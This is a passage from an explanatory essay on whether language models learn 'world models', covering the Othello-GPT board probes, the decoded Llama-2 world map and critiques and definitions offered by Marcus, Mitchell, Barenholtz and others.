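Some readers suspected that the models had just memorised coordinates from sources such as Wikipedia. In reply, henry pointed out that small models draw large smooth blobs, whereas memorised places should appear as isolated spots of land around cities. This is good evidence that the models generalise between nearby coordinates, but they could do so with a rough rule for classifying coordinates as land or water, which needn't be connected to what they know about Paris or Naples.

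The maps may also understate how much geography a model has learned. A person who can draw the continents from memory might still struggle to say what lies at 15° N, 12° E. One commenter, who had asked GPT-4 to draw countries with code in 2023, thought the drawings showed more geographical knowledge than its answers about coordinates. Another suggested asking a model whether a traveller who goes a given distance north and east from Paris would end up on land. Comparing those answers with the coordinate map would test whether the model uses the same geography for both kinds of question.

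## How the pictures were used in the argument over world models

In January 2023, Kenneth Li, who led the Othello-GPT study, presented its results to a wider audience in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Li kept the study's definition of a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. Li argued that the difference between learning a world model and learning surface statistics matters in practice, because a network that relies on accidental correlations may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

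### The crow at the window

Li's essay opens with a parable. Two friends regularly play Othello near an open window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, starts calling out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. The crow could be tracking the game or combining common patterns. Then one friend finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. The other distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

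The three stages of Li's crow story stand for the network's legal moves, the probes and the edits. They are much more convincing together than separately, because if the network had learned only a list of correlations, there would be no reason to expect that changing a readable record of the board would change its moves to match. Li concludes only that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control, and declines to say whether it "understands" anything.

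The crow parable makes the decoded board look more impressive than it is. The crow arranged the seeds in a grid itself, but the experimenters supplied the grid for Othello-GPT's board. The closest equivalent to the seeds is the plot of the probes' weights, which Li describes as a "draped cloth on a ball", but part of its layout may come from the games alone.

### A literal map and its critics

Gurnee and Tegmark moved the argument from a board game to a working language model in October 2023. They took the question of world models "as literally as possible" and tried to extract an actual map. They defined a world model much as Li did, as a compact, coherent and interpretable model of the process behind the training data, and acknowledged that a map alone does not meet this definition.

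Gurnee announced on X "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2", in a post reproduced in the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023). The abstract used the phrase "literal world models" that same week. By 2024 it said only that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within days. In *muddles about models* (Marcus, 2023), he accepted the results but argued that something can correlate with location without representing it. People often mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, so text about cities contains clues to their locations, and researchers had recovered rough geography from such clues as early as 2009. Marcus argued that a world model has to be useful for other purposes, such as navigation or answering unfamiliar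 questions.

Marcus also pointed to the map itself, which shows a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Ernest Davis, who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, proposed asking the model how far one of these misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't match the distance on the map, the model is probably not using the map. Davis would bet "very long odds" that it doesn't match.

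This is a good objection because it specifies what result would count against the map. But the dots are the probe's outputs, which may differ from any position the model uses. When an activation contains little information about a place's location, regression pulls the prediction towards the average of the training places. In a dataset that also covers Europe, Africa and Asia, this moves an obscure American town east, towards the Atlantic. A model could therefore give the right distance even though the dot is misplaced, because it has a good internal position that the probe decodes badly. Ruling this out would require editing the city's position inside the model.

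Davis noted as well that the probe treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, although it is a circle. Two places on the equator at 179° E and 179° W are 2 degrees apart, but 358 degrees apart on this scale. However, the researchers chose the scale, so it reveals little about Llama-2. They could have trained the probe to predict a point on a globe instead,

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

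where φ is latitude and λ is longitude. The two places would then be 0.035 apart on a globe with a radius of 1.

In the LessWrong forum thread *GPT-3.5 can play chess at the 1800 elo level*, one commenter explained how a model could use coordinates for the kind of inference that Marcus and Davis had in mind. To find the country south of Chad, it could convert "Chad" to a position, move south and look up the country there. Going 10 degrees south from about 15° N, 19° E leads to the Central African Republic. A map also saves space, because memorising the distance between every pair of 1,000 cities takes 499,500 numbers, while memorising their coordinates takes only 2,000.

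This is a reason to expect training to favour a map, but, as acknowledged in the discussion, it doesn't prove that any particular model uses one. The commenter asked ChatGPT which countries a direct flight from Ecuador to Sri Lanka would cross. Most of the specific answers seemed right, but ChatGPT said the plane would cross the Atlantic before Brazil. The exchange was with a 2023 model, so it is poor evidence about current ones.

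### Mitchell's change of mind

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), examined a much broader claim than Li's. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation of people and their circumstances. Opponents of this view, such as Subbarao Kambhampati, attributed the success of language models to approximate retrieval from memorised training data.

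In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell treats Othello as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for Sutskever's side. The first study impressed Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, but not Mitchell, who suspected that the nonlinear probes might be computing the board themselves. The tests on an untrained network partly address this concern, though training might also make a move list easier to decode. Mitchell reconsidered when linear probes succeeded. She and several collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

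The discovery of many local rules in Othello-GPT then complicated Mitchell's view. She thinks a world model should capture something causal and abstract, and be easy to use. The edits showed that the board has a causal role. But if Lin and colleagues are right that a bag of heuristics computes the board, she thinks the system is less like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, than like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles ancient astronomers used to fit the planets' motions. Such a system gives mostly correct answers but does not adapt easily to new situations, such as Othello on a 10 by 10 board.

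The network has no tokens for the extra squares in that example, so new rules on the same board are a fairer test. Chawla and colleagues found that networks trained on two such games use much of the same board representation for both. Because those networks were trained on both games, the result doesn't show that a network could adapt to a new one.

Mitchell also suggests that people might form more abstract models than networks do because human working memory, processing speed and energy are limited, so people can't store a huge number of specific rules. A large network can, and may have less need for a compact model. Mitchell concluded in 2025 that claims of abstract world models in language models "are not yet supported by strong evidence".

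### Understanding or word association

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more favourable reading of such internal representations. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding that a network might have:

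- Conceptual understanding, in which a single internal feature connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding, in which the network connects features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts.

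The Othello board fits the second kind of understanding, because it records facts that change with every move. Beckmann and Queloz mention Llama-2's latitude and longitude only as examples of features, which belong to the first kind. In their scheme, the world map is therefore evidence of a more basic understanding than the board is.

Beckmann and Queloz take seriously the objection that correlation is not representation. A network that predicts a complex process well will have internal variables that correlate with the process, because efficient compression requires them. They therefore discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring that a feature help cause the network's behaviour and explain its success. The Othello edits provide this kind of evidence, but there is much less of it for the map. Beckmann and Queloz also expect heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms to coexist in one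 network. On this view, finding a bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT limits what can be concluded from its decoded board but doesn't rule out understanding. Mitchell, by contrast, treats the heuristics as a reason to doubt that the network has a world model.

Elan Barenholtz, in *World Properties without World Models*, reads the decoding results more sceptically. Texts about neighbouring places share words about language, culture and weather, and texts about people who lived at the same time share the vocabulary of their era. A network that tracks these associations will give such names similar activations, and a probe can then predict coordinates and dates even if the network has no further map or timeline. Static word embeddings contain only the kind of "superficial statistics" that Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to rule out. If much of the same information can be decoded from the embeddings,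 successful decoding alone can't show that a language model has more than those statistics.

Barenholtz also applies this reasoning to pain and emotion. Researchers had decoded a character's emotion from a language model's activations using stories that never name the emotion. They meant this to rule out an explanation based on words, but decoding from static embeddings also works well on such stories, because stories about grief share vocabulary even without the word "grief".

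Barenholtz's thesis is about what decoding can prove, not about evidence from interventions or behaviour, so it is compatible with Llama-2 having a map. It is a weaker objection to the Othello board, which Barenholtz did not test, because a record of moves that ignores flips predicts the board much less accurately than the best linear probe. Beckmann and Queloz read the evidence differently, but they also want more than a successful probe before they call something a representation.

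### What "world model" means

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to settle the vocabulary after witnessing "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about". Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

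g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For Othello, w is a game in progress, α lists the moves, g is a probe and φ(w) is the board. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise g could compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model, or φ could describe something meaningless.

They add that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple decoder can get φ(w) directly from the input. They warn that counts of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Whether Llama-2's map counts as learned therefore depends on what we treat as the input. If the input is a place name, simple decoders of its spelling do much worse than the probe. If it is a table of co-occurrences from the training text, much of the map is there before the network processes anything. The disagreement between Gurnee and Tegmark and their critics is partly about which comparison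 matters.

Others use "world model" differently. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, it usually means a network that models an agent's environment. The agents in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) have such a network and a small controller that uses it to choose actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that this kind of network doesn't necessarily contain a world model by their definition. The theoretical paper *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also notes that the term has no precise definition and proposes one based on hidden variables that generate the data.

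| Source | What a world model has to be | Is a decoded state enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Li's essay | An understandable model of the process that produces the sequences | It suggests one; edits show that the network uses it |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | A compact, coherent model of the process behind the data | No, it is an ingredient |
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | A simple description of the world that a simple decoder can recover | Yes, but it is learned only if the input doesn't give it as easily |
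| Ha and Schmidhuber | A compressed representation that helps to predict an environment | No |
| Marcus | A structured representation that supports new inferences | No |
| Vafa and colleagues | Acceptance of exactly the sequences the rules allow | No, the test looks only at outputs |
| Mitchell | Something causal, abstract and easy to use | No |

Two people can agree about every experiment on Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest separating a weak sense of the term, in which someone can decode the state of the world from the language model, from a strong sense, in which the world model is also coherent, affects the language model's behaviour and generalises to new situations. They think language models mostly have world models in the weak sense.

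### Whether a toy game is evidence about language models

Othello-GPT matters most as a counterexample. The sceptics Li was answering had argued that next-token prediction can't, even in principle, produce more than surface statistics. Because that claim is so general, one network that learns a usable board from move lists is enough to refute it. Gurnee and Tegmark cite the board games as the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can produce world models.

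A counterexample shows only that something can happen, so it doesn't establish what happens in a particular language model. Li acknowledges that researchers know at best a small part of the world model they would be looking for in a real language model.

Van Duijn and colleagues expect a network to recover only as much of the world's structure as its training data require. People write only about the parts of the world they find worth describing, so a model trained on ordinary text may end up with "a collection of partly inconsistent sketches". The contrast between the networks trained on random games and those trained on championship games gives this view some support.

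One reader of Mitchell's first essay asked why the board isn't just another statistical property of the moves, since the moves completely determine it. If "statistics" includes everything a network could compute from a sequence, no experiment on Othello could show more than statistics. The dispute makes sense only if "surface statistics" is limited to patterns of which moves occur together and excludes the result of replaying the game.

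### Whether a static map is a model

Mitchell describes a scale proposed by MIT professor Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table contains only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery can show their future positions, and a simulator can also predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 percent heavier. Mitchell places the geography found in word vectors and place names at the level of a map. The Othello board is harder to place, since the network recomputes it as the game goes on but predicts only the next move.

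Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count maps as world models and deliberately don't require simulation. They also deny that accurate prediction is enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game.

The opposing view goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality so that they can try out alternatives before acting. Marcus considers models that a system can't use for further purposes "scarcely worthy of the name". Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, cites Alan Turing's chess program, which updated its model after every move, as an early example of a proper world model. Othello-GPT also updates its board after every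 move, although no programmer put the board there.

Cities don't move, so it would be odd to reject a map of them for being static. It is fairer to require that the model use its map to work out distances, routes and neighbours it hasn't memorised. That is Davis's test, and experiments can settle whether a model passes it. The answer may differ for a whole AI system because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, an agent can keep an explicit map in a file and consult it.

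### What the pictures added

The pictures made the claims specific enough to test. The map shows some American cities in the Atlantic, which a reader couldn't learn from an R² of 0.91, so Marcus and Davis could ask about particular cities. Similarly, the edited Othello boards let anyone who knows the rules check whether a predicted move fits the changed position.

The pictures also spread quickly. By the time Marcus replied, the map paper had attracted 1.6 million views on X. The researcher Sebastian Ruder devoted a newsletter issue titled *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* to it. Chomba Bupe, an early critic on X, objected that such layouts had long been produced by self-organising maps, an older kind of network that places similar inputs near each other on a grid. Readers who saw only the picture missed Gurnee and Tegmark's warning in the paper about country features.

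The sceptics' best-known picture, the Manhattan map full of impossible streets, has also been cited without some of its qualifications. A 2025 article in Quanta Magazine used the Manhattan study to explain why a coherent model matters, reporting that the network's performance "cratered" when researchers blocked 1 percent of streets. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise describe the collapse after detours and the impossible streets as if they always went together. But the network trained on random walks produced impossible streets and still coped well with occasional detours.
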